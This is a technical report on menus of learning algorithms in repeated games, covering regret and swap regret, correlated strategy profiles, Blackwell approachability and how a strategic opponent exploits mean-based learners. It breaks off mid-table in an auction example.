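# Menus of learning algorithms: fixing in advance what a learner will offer a strategic opponent

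## Committing to a learning algorithm before play

In the theory of repeated games, the menu of a learning algorithm is the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about by playing against it. If a player commits to an algorithm before the first round and lets the opponent see it, the opponent can choose any outcome on the menu but no others. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider introduced the term in February 2024, in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, while studying which algorithm a player should use against an opponent whose aims the player does not know. Menus are much easier to compare than algorithms, because two algorithms can differ in many details that never affect anyone's payoff.

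The question matters in practice because programs now set many prices and enter many bids. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms, and that many such marketplaces supply algorithms to their participants as a product. Anyone who can work out how such a program reacts has a reason to exploit the reaction.

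### The repeated game

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. Here there are two players, a learner and an optimizer. The learner commits to a learning algorithm before the first round. The optimizer knows that algorithm and plans a whole sequence of moves to earn as much as possible.

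The prisoner's dilemma will serve as the running example. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the payoffs are as follows, with the optimizer's first:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Optimizer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting than by cooperating, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, they get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by both cooperating. An outcome is a pair of actions with the optimizer's first, so (D, C) means that the optimizer defects and the learner cooperates.

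Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The optimizer's mixed strategy is x and the learner's is y. If the optimizer cooperates with probability 1/2 and the learner with probability 1/4, the learner's expected payoff, written u_L(x, y), is 3 × 1/8 + 5 × 3/8 + 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 2.625. The theory considers the average of these payoffs over T rounds as T grows without limit. A gain in a single round, or in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, does not affect this average in the limit.

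Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that the learner knows only its own payoffs, while the optimizer knows both players'. They also assume that after each round each player sees the other's full mixed strategy, though a real opponent would usually see only the action drawn from it. If two plans are equally good for the optimizer, it is assumed to pick the one that is better for the learner. Most of these assumptions favor the optimizer. An opponent who knows less cannot achieve any additional outcomes, though it may well choose a different one.

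### Rules from past play to the next move

A learning algorithm is a rule that takes the history of play and returns the learner's mixed strategy for the next round. In symbols, yₜ = Aₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the learner's strategy in round t and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the optimizer's strategies in the earlier rounds. The formula omits the learner's own past strategies because the rule already determines them. The definition doesn't require the learner to improve, so "always defect" counts as a learning algorithm, as does tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

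Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm from the 1990s that Hartline presents under the name exponential weights, comes closer to the everyday meaning of learning. The learner keeps a weight for each action, all equal to 1 at the start, and plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round it looks at what each action would have earned against the opponent's move and multiplies that action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power of payoff/h. Here h is the largest possible payoff and ε, the learning rate, sets how fast the learner reacts. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, a weight doubles whenever its action would have earned 1. Three rounds with two actions, A and B, might go like this:

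| Round | Weights of A and B | Probability of A | Payoffs of A and B this round | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 1 and 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | 0 and 1 | 1/5 |

By round 3 the learner favours A, just as B becomes the better action, so it loses most of that round's payoff. B's weight then doubles to 2, and the learner begins to shift back towards B.

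In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the learner shifts steadily toward defection. Defection earns 2 more than cooperation against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so with ε = 1 and h = 5 the ratio of defection's weight to cooperation's grows by at least about 15 per cent a round. After thirty rounds the ratio is at least 64 to 1, whatever the optimizer has done.

### Regret and swap regret

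The usual yardstick for a learning algorithm is regret: how much more the learner would have earned with the best single action, the opponent's moves held fixed. Per round, it is

(1/T) · [ maxⱼ Σₜ u_L(xₜ, j) − Σₜ u_L(xₜ, yₜ) ],

where j runs over the learner's actions. In the three rounds above, A alone would have earned 2 and the learner expected about 1.37, which makes the average regret about 0.21. Three rounds are few. With a well-chosen learning rate, as Hartline shows, the average regret of multiplicative weights is at most 2h√(ln n / T) for a learner with n actions. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, that comes to less than 0.02. An algorithm whose average regret goes to zero against every opponent is a no-regret algorithm.

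A learner must randomize to get such a guarantee. Suppose its action in each round is predictable, for instance because it always plays whichever action has done best so far. An adversary who sets the payoffs can give that action 0 and every other action 1. The learner then earns nothing, while playing some single action throughout would have earned at least half the maximum, so the average regret never falls below 1/2.

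Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with a fixed substitute:

(1/T) · [ maxπ Σₜ u_L(xₜ, π(yₜ)) − Σₜ u_L(xₜ, yₜ) ].

Here π ranges over all ways of assigning each action a substitute, which may be the action itself. Ordinary regret considers only those π that assign every action the same substitute, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. An algorithm is no-swap-regret if its average swap regret goes to zero against every opponent.

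The two measures differ in a version of rock-paper-scissors that Hartline uses, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to each player. Suppose the optimizer plays scissors and the learner plays paper in odd rounds, and they swap moves in even rounds.

| | Learner's actual payoff | With rock | With paper | With scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd rounds** | −1 | 1 | −1 | −6 |
| **Even rounds** | 1 | −1 | −6 | 1 |
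| **Average** | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

The best single action is rock, which would have averaged 0, the same as the learner got, so the learner has no regret. But if it had played rock wherever it played paper and kept its scissors, it would have won every round and averaged 1, so its average swap regret is 1. The learner's own choices separated the rounds in which the optimizer played scissors from the rest, but it used that distinction poorly. Hartline's general point is that a learner that changes its action reveals information about when circumstances differ, and vanishing swap regret means that it has fully exploited that information.

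An example of this kind needs at least three actions. With only two actions, A and B, comparing the learner's play with "always A" changes only the rounds in which it played B, which is the same as replacing B with A. Zero regret therefore implies zero swap regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, both measures equal twice the share of rounds that end in (C, C) plus the share that end in (D, C), because in these rounds the learner cooperated when it would have gained by defecting. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

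No-swap-regret algorithms exist, though this is less obvious than it is for ordinary regret. Hartline describes a 2007 construction by Blum and Mansour. The learner runs one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each of its n actions, and in every round each copy proposes a mixed strategy. The learner then plays a mixed strategy y chosen so that drawing a copy with the probabilities in y, and following its proposal, gives each action the same probability that it has in y. Such a y always exists because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Each copy receives the round's payoffs scaled by the probability that y gives its action, so the copy for paper is scored on the rounds in which the learner plays paper. If no copy has an average regret above r, the learner's average swap regret is at most n × r.

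### Moving first

Both measures hold the opponent's moves fixed. This is reasonable for something like the weather, which doesn't react to the learner, but doubtful for a strategic opponent who has read the algorithm and can plan moves around it.

Economists use the name Stackelberg game for a situation in which one player, the leader, moves first and in public, and the other, the follower, replies. Committing to a learning algorithm is a first move of this kind in a larger game, whose moves are whole plans for all T rounds. The learner leads by choosing its algorithm; the optimizer follows by choosing the sequence of moves that earns it most against that algorithm. (Hartline, like much of the literature, looks at the stage game instead and gives the name "leader" to the optimizer, who can play one fixed mixed strategy until the learner has adapted to it.)

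A visible commitment matters because it changes which reply is best. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma the optimizer should defect. It should also defect, in every round, against a learner committed to always defecting, and both then average 1. Now let the learner commit to tit-for-tat. An optimizer that defects throughout gets 5 once and 1 ever after. If it alternates between defecting and cooperating it gets 5 and 0 by turns, an average of 2.5. Steady cooperation brings 3, and no plan has a higher long-run average. The learner gets 3 as well. (The optimizer can still defect in the last round, but that gain of 2 disappears from the average.)

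The benefit of committing depends on the optimizer knowing the rule and believing that the learner will follow it. An optimizer that mistook the learner for a constant defector would defect from the start, and tit-for-tat would then defect in every later round. The learner also has to follow the rule even when deviating looks attractive. Against an optimizer that cooperates in every round, defecting would have given the learner a payoff of 5 per round instead of 3, so tit-for-tat has an average regret of 2, which makes it a bad algorithm by the usual standard. But the optimizer would not have cooperated with a learner committed to defection.

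Commitment can also hurt the player who makes it. Suppose a shop (the learner) publishes its pricing rule to a regular customer (the optimizer): a unit costs 100 if the customer bought one the week before, and 70 otherwise. If a unit is worth 120 to the customer in any week, buying every week yields a gain of 20 a week. Buying every second week, always at 70, yields 50 each time, or 25 a week on average. The customer will therefore skip every other week, and the shop will take in an average of 35 a week instead of 100. If a unit is worth 160 to the customer, buying every week is better, with a weekly gain of 60 rather than 45, and the shop takes in the full 100.

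The value of a commitment depends on the opponent, and a firm that publishes one algorithm for everyone cannot choose its opponents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the example of a market designer or large corporation that must publish its algorithm up front and then faces many unknown optimizers. If the learner knew the optimizer's payoffs, it could work out the optimizer's reply to each algorithm and commit to the one with the best result for itself. When it does not know them, the result of each algorithm depends on which payoff function the optimizer turns out to have. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies the intermediate case, in which the learner knows only how probable the different payoff functions are.

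Related research takes the learner's algorithm as given and studies how an optimizer can best play against it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) classifies these problems by what the optimizer knows, which learner it faces and what level of reward it is trying to reach. Research on menus instead studies how to choose the algorithm.

### Two senses of "menu"

In the research literature, a menu is the range of outcomes the opponent can reach given the learner's algorithm. The shop's customer can end up buying every week at 100, buying every second week at 70, never buying, or dividing the year among these patterns. The shop's rule determines that range, even though nobody has written it down. Economics also uses the term more literally. *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions*, for example, studies a principal (the party that sets the terms) who offers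 an agent an explicit list of strategies in each round and learns from what the agent picks.

"Menu" could also refer to the collection of policies from which a designer allows a learner to choose. For example, a retailer might let its pricing program select only from three approved price schedules. This report calls that collection a policy set to distinguish it from a menu. The two are connected, since restricting what the learner can do puts some outcomes out of the opponent's reach. But the learner may keep choosing within its policy set as play proceeds, whereas a menu describes what remains possible for the opponent once the learner has committed to one particular algorithm.

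Only the opponent's menu has a developed theory. Its results cover which sets of outcomes can be menus and how to derive an algorithm from a menu. In their talk *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider recommend designing the menu first and then the algorithm. In *Menus*, a survey letter published in January 2026 by SIGecom, the computer scientists' association for economics and computation, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe how menus can be used to compare algorithms, to choose one when the opponent's objectives are uncertain, and to tell when an opponent can manipulate a learner by varying its play over time. They conclude that no-swap-regret algorithms are an "optimal" commitment for robust learning. The quotation marks are theirs, and the prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to keep them. A no-swap-regret learner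 ends up defecting in that game, and if the opponent defects in return, each gets 1, whereas tit-for-tat would have brought both of them 3.

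## What a menu is and which sets can be one

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner gets a payoff of 1 from constant defection and 3 from tit-for-tat, because the two algorithms leave the optimizer different outcomes to choose from. An outcome here is the result of the whole repeated game, so the theory needs a compact way to describe it.

### One table for a whole game

A transcript of the game lists both players' mixed strategies in every round. Most of this detail has no effect on average payoffs, which depend only on how often each pair of actions came up. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore replace the transcript with a correlated strategy profile (CSP), a table with the share of rounds that went to each pair. After T rounds it is

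φ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ ⊗ yₜ.

If the optimizer plays the mixed strategy x and the learner plays y, then x ⊗ y is a table whose entry for the pair (i, j) is the probability that the optimizer plays i multiplied by the probability that the learner plays j. If the optimizer cooperates with probability 1/2 and the learner with probability 1/4, the entries are 1/8 for (C, C), 3/8 for (C, D), 1/8 for (D, C) and 3/8 for (D, D). The CSP is the average of these tables over all rounds.

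The learner's average payoff is then u_L(φ) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ u_L(i, j), and the same formula with u_O gives the optimizer's. Neither the CSP nor the average payoffs depend on the order of the rounds. For example, twenty rounds of (C, C) followed by twenty of (D, D) give the same CSP, and the same average payoff to each player, as forty rounds that alternate between the two.

Regret also depends only on the CSP. The average regret is

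maxₖ Σᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ u_L(i, k) − u_L(φ),

where k runs over the learner's actions. Swap regret allows a different substitute k for each action j:

Σⱼ maxₖ Σᵢ φᵢⱼ [u_L(i, k) − u_L(i, j)].

In the previous section's rock-paper-scissors example, the CSP puts half its weight on (scissors, paper) and half on (paper, scissors), so this formula again gives a swap regret of 1. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, point out that with any number of players, neither payoffs nor the gain from a fixed substitution depends on the order of play.

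The profile is "correlated" because the players' actions can occur in combinations that independent randomizing would not produce. In their talk, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use a rock-paper-scissors learner who copies the optimizer's last move. If the optimizer alternates between paper and rock, the players play (rock, paper) in half of the rounds and (paper, rock) in the other half. Each plays rock half the time, but they never play it in the same round. Two players randomizing independently at these rates would both play rock in a quarter of the rounds.

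### The set of reachable outcomes

In a game of T rounds, each sequence of moves that the optimizer could play against an algorithm A, together with the learner's replies, produces a CSP. The T-round menu of A is the convex hull of these CSPs, which consists of the CSPs and all their weighted averages.

The averages belong in the menu because the optimizer may randomize over whole plans. Suppose a learner cooperates forever if the optimizer cooperates in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. No single plan leads to (C, C) in half of the rounds and (D, D) in the rest, but the optimizer can get this mixture in expectation by tossing a coin before the game to choose between always cooperating and always defecting. Collina and colleagues note that the T-round menu is exactly the set of expected CSPs that the optimizer can achieve when it may use any policy, including adaptive and randomized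 ones.

As T grows, the T-round menus normally converge to a limit, called the menu of A and written M(A). This means that the Hausdorff distance between them and M(A), which is the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other, goes to zero. In a long enough game, the optimizer can therefore get within any given distance of every point of M(A), and it cannot end up farther than that from M(A).

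The simplest example is a learner who always defects. Every round then has the form xₜ ⊗ D, and so does the average. The menu is the set of all x ⊗ D, a line segment from (C, D) to (D, D). The optimizer gets 0 at (C, D) and 1 at (D, D), so it chooses (D, D).

Tit-for-tat takes a little more work. Write xₜ(C) and yₜ(C) for the two players' probabilities of cooperating in round t. Rounds with matching actions add equally to both players' rates of cooperation, so any difference between the rates comes from the mismatched pairs:

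φ(C, D) − φ(D, C) = (1/T) Σₜ [xₜ(C) − yₜ(C)] = (1/T) [x_T(C) − 1].

The second step holds because the learner copies the optimizer's previous move, so yₜ₊₁(C) = xₜ(C). These two terms have opposite signs and cancel, leaving only the optimizer's last move and the learner's opening cooperation. (D, C) can therefore occur at most one more time than (C, D), and in the limit the two pairs occur equally often.

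The only constraint tit-for-tat imposes is that (C, D) and (D, C) occur equally often in the long run. The optimizer can get (C, C) by always cooperating, (D, D) by always defecting, and half (C, D) and half (D, C) by alternating. It can reach any mixture of these by dividing the rounds among the three plans, so the menu of tit-for-tat is the triangle with these three outcomes as corners. The optimizer's payoffs at the corners are 3, 1 and 2.5, so it chooses to always cooperate.

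The cancellation is a case of Akin's lemma, a result about rules that depend only on the previous round. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) extends the lemma to any finite number of rounds, so long-run frequencies no longer have to be assumed to converge. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) tabulates the constraint that each deterministic rule of this kind imposes in the prisoner's dilemma. For grim trigger, which cooperates until the optimizer's first defection and defects ever after, the constraint is that (D, C) has a long-run share of zero. The constraint doesn't always determine the menu. The table has no constraint for the rule that repeats the learner's own last action, but a learner who starts out cooperating under this rule cooperates forever, so its menu is the segment of all x ⊗ C.

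Here are the menus of five algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Learner's algorithm | Corners of the menu | Optimizer's payoff at each corner | Learner's payoff at the optimizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (C, D); (D, D) | 0; 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate with probability 1/2 | ½(C, C) + ½(C, D); ½(D, C) + ½(D, D) | 1.5; 3 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between C and D | ½(C, C) + ½(C, D); ½(C, C) + ½(D, D); ½(D, C) + ½(C, D); ½(D, C) + ½(D, D) | 1.5; 2; 2.5; 3 | 0.5 |
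| Grim trigger | (C, C); (C, D); (D, D) | 3; 0; 1 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | (C, C); (D, D); ½(C, D) + ½(D, C) | 3; 1; 2.5 | 3 |

A learner who alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates half the time, as does one who chooses between them at random with equal probability. The alternating learner's menu is larger because the optimizer can time its own moves to the learner's. With these payoffs, the optimizer defects throughout against either learner. But an optimizer who earned 1 for matching the learner's action and 0 otherwise would average 1 against the alternating learner and 1/2 against the random one.

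### A game of two moves

Menus reduce the commitment problem to two moves. The learner picks a menu M, which must be the menu of some algorithm. The optimizer then picks a point φ in M that maximizes u_O(φ), and the players receive u_L(φ) and u_O(φ). Because payoffs are linear in φ, the optimizer always has a best choice at a corner of the menu.

Showing that this short game has the same result as the long one requires a proof. In the long game, the optimizer may have no best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* explains that this can happen because the optimizer's payoff need not vary continuously with its moves. Suppose, for example, that from round two onwards the learner cooperates if the optimizer gave cooperation any positive probability in round one, and defects otherwise. The optimizer would like to choose the smallest positive probability, but no such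 number exists.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore let the optimizer use any plan whose average payoff is within ε of the highest achievable. Among these plans they take the one best for the learner, then let T go to infinity and ε to zero. They prove that the learner's payoff in this limit equals its payoff at the point the optimizer picks from the menu. In one direction, the optimizer's favourite point is a limit of CSPs from longer and longer games. Payoffs are continuous in the CSP, so in long games these CSPs give the optimizer nearly its best payoff. In the other direction, the CSPs of nearly best plans for longer and longer games all lie in a bounded set, so a subsequence converges, and its limit is a favourite point of the optimizer in the menu.

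In both versions of the game, the optimizer is assumed to break ties in the learner's favour. The learner's payoff can depend on this assumption. If the optimizer's payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 6 and nothing else changes, alternating against tit-for-tat brings the optimizer an average of 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation. The learner gets 3 from cooperation and 2.5 from alternation, so the optimizer cooperates by assumption and the learner gets 3. If the payoff is slightly higher, at 6.01, the optimizer does better by alternating, and the learner's average falls to 2.5.

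At 5.99, however, the learner gets 3 without the assumption. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that near any payoff function with a tie, there is a region of payoff functions for which the learner does almost as well without the assumption as it does under the favourable tie-break. But a learner who does not know the optimizer's payoffs cannot know which side of the tie it is on.

### The test for a valid menu

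If the learner could pick any convex set as its menu, it would offer the single outcome (C, D), which is worth 5 to it, and leave the optimizer no choice. No algorithm can enforce this, because the optimizer can simply defect. In their 2024 paper on Pareto-optimal algorithms, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues determine exactly which sets some algorithm can enforce:

*A closed convex set M of CSPs is a valid menu if and only if, for every mixed strategy x of the optimizer, there is a mixed strategy y of the learner such that x ⊗ y lies in M.*

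For one half of the proof, suppose that the optimizer plays the same x in every round. Whatever the learner does, the CSP is the average of the tables x ⊗ yₜ, which is x ⊗ ȳ, where ȳ is the learner's average strategy. Every T-round menu therefore contains a point of this form. As T grows, a subsequence of the averages ȳ converges to a strategy y, so x ⊗ y belongs to the limit menu. A menu must therefore contain such a point for every x.

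Tit-for-tat's menu passes the test, as every menu must. The pairs (C, D) and (D, C) have equal shares in x ⊗ y exactly when both players cooperate with the same probability, so for each x the triangle contains x ⊗ x and no other point of the form x ⊗ y.

Testing whether a set is a menu requires checking the optimizer's mixed actions as well as its pure ones. For example, the segment from (C, C) to (D, D), on which the players always match, contains a suitable point if the optimizer always cooperates and another if it always defects. But the players move simultaneously, so if the optimizer randomizes equally in every round, any learner will mismatch half the time, and the segment is therefore not a menu.

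### Blackwell's theorem

The other half of the proof must account for the learner choosing yₜ before it sees xₜ. The condition guarantees a good reply to each x, but choosing that reply requires knowing x.

If the payoff is a single number, this lack of knowledge does no harm. By the minimax theorem, a player can guarantee itself as much by committing to a mixed strategy first as by replying to an opponent whose mixed strategy it knows. In 1956 David Blackwell asked what happens if the payoff is a vector of several numbers and the player wants it to lie in a given convex set. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which the minimax theorem has no counterpart. Each of two players picks a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the numbers to be equal. The first player can copy the second player's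 number if it knows that number, but no number fixed in advance will match every choice. The triangle of tit-for-tat is the same example in another form, since it contains exactly those CSPs in which both players cooperate at the same rate.

Blackwell found that the difficulty disappears when the players repeat the game and only the average matters. Let S be a closed convex set. If for every x there is a y that puts the payoff vector in S, then some algorithm makes the distance between the average payoff vector and S go to zero, whatever the opponent does. For menus, the payoff vector of a round is the table xₜ ⊗ yₜ, so the average payoff vector is the CSP.

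The proof uses halfspaces, where a halfspace is the set of all φ that satisfy one linear inequality θ · φ ≤ c, and θ assigns a weight to each pair of actions. Let H be any halfspace that contains S, and let the learner's loss be θ · (x ⊗ y). For every x, the learner has a reply y that puts x ⊗ y in S, which keeps the loss at or below c. Because the loss is a single number, the minimax theorem gives the learner one fixed strategy, y_H, that keeps the loss at or below c against every x. The learner can therefore stay inside any one of these halfspaces without knowing the optimizer's next move.

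Abernethy and colleagues also prove the converse, so having a reply to each x and having a safe strategy for each halfspace are equivalent. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) starts from this equivalence and goes on to steer play towards several convex sets at once. (It fails when several learners randomize independently, a case for a later section.)

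Blackwell's algorithm, which *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) describes, combines such safe strategies across rounds. After each round the learner computes the average φ̄ so far. If φ̄ is in S, the learner can make any move. Otherwise, the learner finds the point p of S nearest to φ̄ and draws the plane through p perpendicular to the line from p to φ̄. S lies entirely on the side of this plane away from φ̄, and the learner plays the strategy that keeps the next round on that side too.

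Each new round then moves the average toward S, or at worst sideways. If dₜ is the distance between the average and S after t rounds, a short calculation gives (t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + 2, where 2 is the largest possible squared distance between two tables of probabilities. Therefore d_T ≤ √(2/T), so after 10,000 rounds the average is within about 0.014 of S.

In Blackwell's algorithm for the triangle of tit-for-tat, the learner's move depends on how often (D, C) and (C, D) have occurred. If (D, C) has occurred more often, the relevant halfspace contains all CSPs in which (D, C) has at most the share of (C, D), and only defecting is safe against every x. If the two pairs have occurred equally often, the average lies in the triangle and the learner may play anything; suppose it cooperates. Against an optimizer who plays only pure actions, the algorithm is then exactly tit-for-tat. The learner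 starts by cooperating, defects once the optimizer has defected, and keeps defecting until the optimizer cooperates again.

### Padding a menu

Blackwell's algorithm keeps long-run play inside S, but the optimizer may be unable to reach all of S. A learner who always defects, for example, stays inside the set of all CSPs, though its own menu is only a segment. To finish the proof, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to enlarge a menu. Let A be an algorithm with menu M, and let M′ be any closed convex set of CSPs that contains M. Their new algorithm has the menu M′ and works as follows:

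1. Let K be the smallest whole number above √T. The learner draws up a list of targets, consisting of all CSPs whose entries are multiples of 1/K and which lie within 1/K of M′.
2. In the opening rounds the optimizer names a target, using its own moves as a code. Meanwhile the learner plays a fixed action.
3. Both players follow a schedule in cycles of K rounds. If the target gives the pair (i, j) a share φᵢⱼ, they play that pair K × φᵢⱼ times per cycle.
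4. If the optimizer ever departs from the schedule, the learner disregards everything that has happened so far and runs A for the rest of the game.

In a prisoner's dilemma of 10,000 rounds, K is 101. There are 182,104 tables whose four entries are multiples of 1/101, so a sequence of 18 moves, each C or D, is enough to identify any of them. If K were 10 and the target were 70 per cent (C, C) and 30 per cent (D, D), each cycle would consist of seven rounds of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection.

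The optimizer can get within 1/K of any point of M′ by keeping to the schedule, and 1/K shrinks to zero as T grows. It also cannot get outside M′. If it leaves the schedule after a share s of the rounds, the CSP of the whole game is a weighted average, with weight s on a table close to the target and weight 1 − s on a table close to M. The target lies in or next to M′, M lies inside M′, and M′ is convex, so the average also lies in or next to M′. The opening code, the unfinished cycle and the round of the departure become negligible as T grows. If the optimizer leaves so late that A has no time to converge, the remaining rounds are too few to affect the average noticeably.

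The fallback therefore doesn't have to deter the optimizer from leaving the schedule. If the optimizer prefers a point of M to every target, it can leave at once, and the result is still on the menu.

Applying the construction to "always defect", with (C, C) as the addition, gives an algorithm close to grim trigger. If the optimizer names (C, C), both players cooperate until the optimizer first defects, and the learner defects from then on. The enlarged menu has the corners (C, C), (C, D) and (D, D), the same as for grim trigger in the table above.

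The rest of the proof has two steps. Given a set that passes the test, Blackwell's algorithm provides a menu inside it. Padding then enlarges that menu until it fills the set.

### Choosing the menu first

The characterization makes it practical to design the menu before the algorithm, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recommend. Designers usually build an algorithm to minimize some measure of regret and accept whatever menu it produces.

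Tit-for-tat did badly against the optimizer with the payoff of 6.01 because its menu included the corner for steady alternation. A designer who wants to remove that corner, but keep both players' rates of cooperation equal, can take the smallest convex set that contains x ⊗ x for every x. This set passes the test by construction. Mismatched pairs can make up all rounds in the triangle but at most half in this set, so steady alternation is excluded. The optimizer's best choice is then to cooperate with a probability of about 0.9975 in every round, and the learner gets just under 3 instead of 2.5. Blackwell's algorithm, aimed at this set, has exactly this set as its menu, even without padding. This algorithm would have been difficult to find by adjusting tit-for-tat.

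To run Blackwell's algorithm, the learner needs to know the target set and the optimizer's past moves, but not the optimizer's payoffs. It also has to find a safe strategy for a new halfspace in every round. Abernethy and colleagues show that a no-regret algorithm can choose these halfspaces. In each round the algorithm proposes a halfspace, the learner plays a strategy that is safe for that halfspace, and the algorithm uses the outcome as feedback for its next proposal. If the algorithm's average regret vanishes, the average outcome approaches the target set. An algorithm for approaching target sets can also be converted into a no-regret algorithm, so progress on either problem carries over to the other.

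Testing whether a set is a valid menu is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where a single probability describes x, but much harder in large games. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, even when a few linear inequalities describe the set. This means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

A designer can avoid the test by starting from a set already known to be a valid menu and adding outcomes to it, since every closed convex set that contains a valid menu is also valid. A learner who wants no regret would naturally start from the menu that all no-swap-regret algorithms share, which the next section describes. If the learner suspects that its opponent has a particular payoff function, it can add an outcome that is good for itself and that such an opponent would choose. It then offers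 a schedule for reaching that outcome and falls back on a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule. However, an opponent with quite different payoffs may also choose the new outcome, and the learner may then do worse than if it had kept the original menu.

### Speed, discounting and menus that do not settle

A menu describes a limit, and two algorithms with the same menu may take very different numbers of rounds to get close to it. The padding construction is slow in short games. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, K is 11 and the optimizer needs nine moves to name its target, so the code takes up almost a tenth of the game.

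Menus also give every round the same weight. If the optimizer discounts the future, the order of play matters again and the CSP no longer determines its payoff. Suppose each round counts 0.6 times as much to the optimizer as the round before. Alternating against tit-for-tat, starting with a defection, then gives it a discounted average of 5/(1 + 0.6) = 3.125 per round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. The menu point for alternation is still worth 2.5, so anyone who relied on the menu would wrongly expect this optimizer to cooperate.

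Some algorithms have T-round menus that do not converge as T grows. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mention an algorithm that runs multiplicative weights if T is even and always plays the same action if T is odd. In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as that action, the menus for even T approach the segment of all x ⊗ D, while those for odd T remain at the segment of all x ⊗ C. Every algorithm's menus converge along some sequence of game lengths, and each such limit is a valid menu, so an algorithm whose menus do not converge overall has a collection of menus instead of one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues left open whether the menus of multiplicative weights converge in every game. The obstacle is that a sequence of moves that leads to some CSP in a long game may lead to a different one when the optimizer stretches it to fit a longer game.

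## How an opponent manipulates a learner, and which menu prevents it

An opponent can predict most of what multiplicative weights will do from the running total of rewards for each of the learner's actions. The opponent's moves affect these totals, so it can let one action build up a high total and then make that action's rewards low. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defined the class of algorithms that share this weakness and showed that a seller can use it to take almost everything a buyer gains from trading.

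### Algorithms that follow running totals

Let σⱼ(t) = Σₛ u_L(xₛ, j) be the total the learner would have earned by playing action j in each of the first t rounds. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays j with probability at most γ whenever σⱼ(t) is more than γT below the total of some other action. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that goes to zero as T grows. Unless the highest totals are close together, a mean-based algorithm nearly always plays a best response to the opponent's average past play.

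Multiplicative weights, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3 are all mean-based. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader gives each action a random bonus at the start, then plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, including the bonus. EXP3 is a variant of multiplicative weights for learners who see only the payoff of the action they played.

These algorithms count old payoffs as much as recent ones. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, A and B, with payoffs between 0 and 1 in a game of T = 10,000 rounds, and A's total payoff so far is 1,000 higher than B's. At the usual learning rate of √(ln 2/T), A's weight is about 4,000 times B's. If B now earns 1 in every round and A earns nothing, the learner still plays A almost exclusively for hundreds of rounds, and the two weights become equal only after 1,000 rounds.

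This isn't obviously foolish because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, a learner in a bad run cannot tell whether the bad rounds are an anomaly or will continue. But an opponent who knows the algorithm can decide how long the bad run lasts.

### An auction that takes the buyer's whole value

In the auction of Braverman and colleagues, the seller is the optimizer and the buyer is the learner. The seller has one item to sell in every round. The buyer's value for it is drawn afresh each time from a fixed distribution, and the buyer sees the value before bidding and learns separately for each possible value. The authors had search advertising in mind. An advertiser may be the only bidder for a keyword, such as the name of its own company, and still face a minimum price that the search engine sets by an unpublished formula and can change at any time. They also cite an analysis of Bing auctions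 by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, who found bidding there largely consistent with no-regret learning. (That doesn't show that the bidders were mean-based, which is a narrower property.)

Suppose the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 1/2. A seller can earn at most 1/4 per round with a fixed price. Instead, the seller accepts two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 never wins, while a bid of 1 always wins and costs nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half.

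| Buyer's value | Behaviour of a mean-based buyer | Average value received | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Bids 1 for two thirds of the game, then 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
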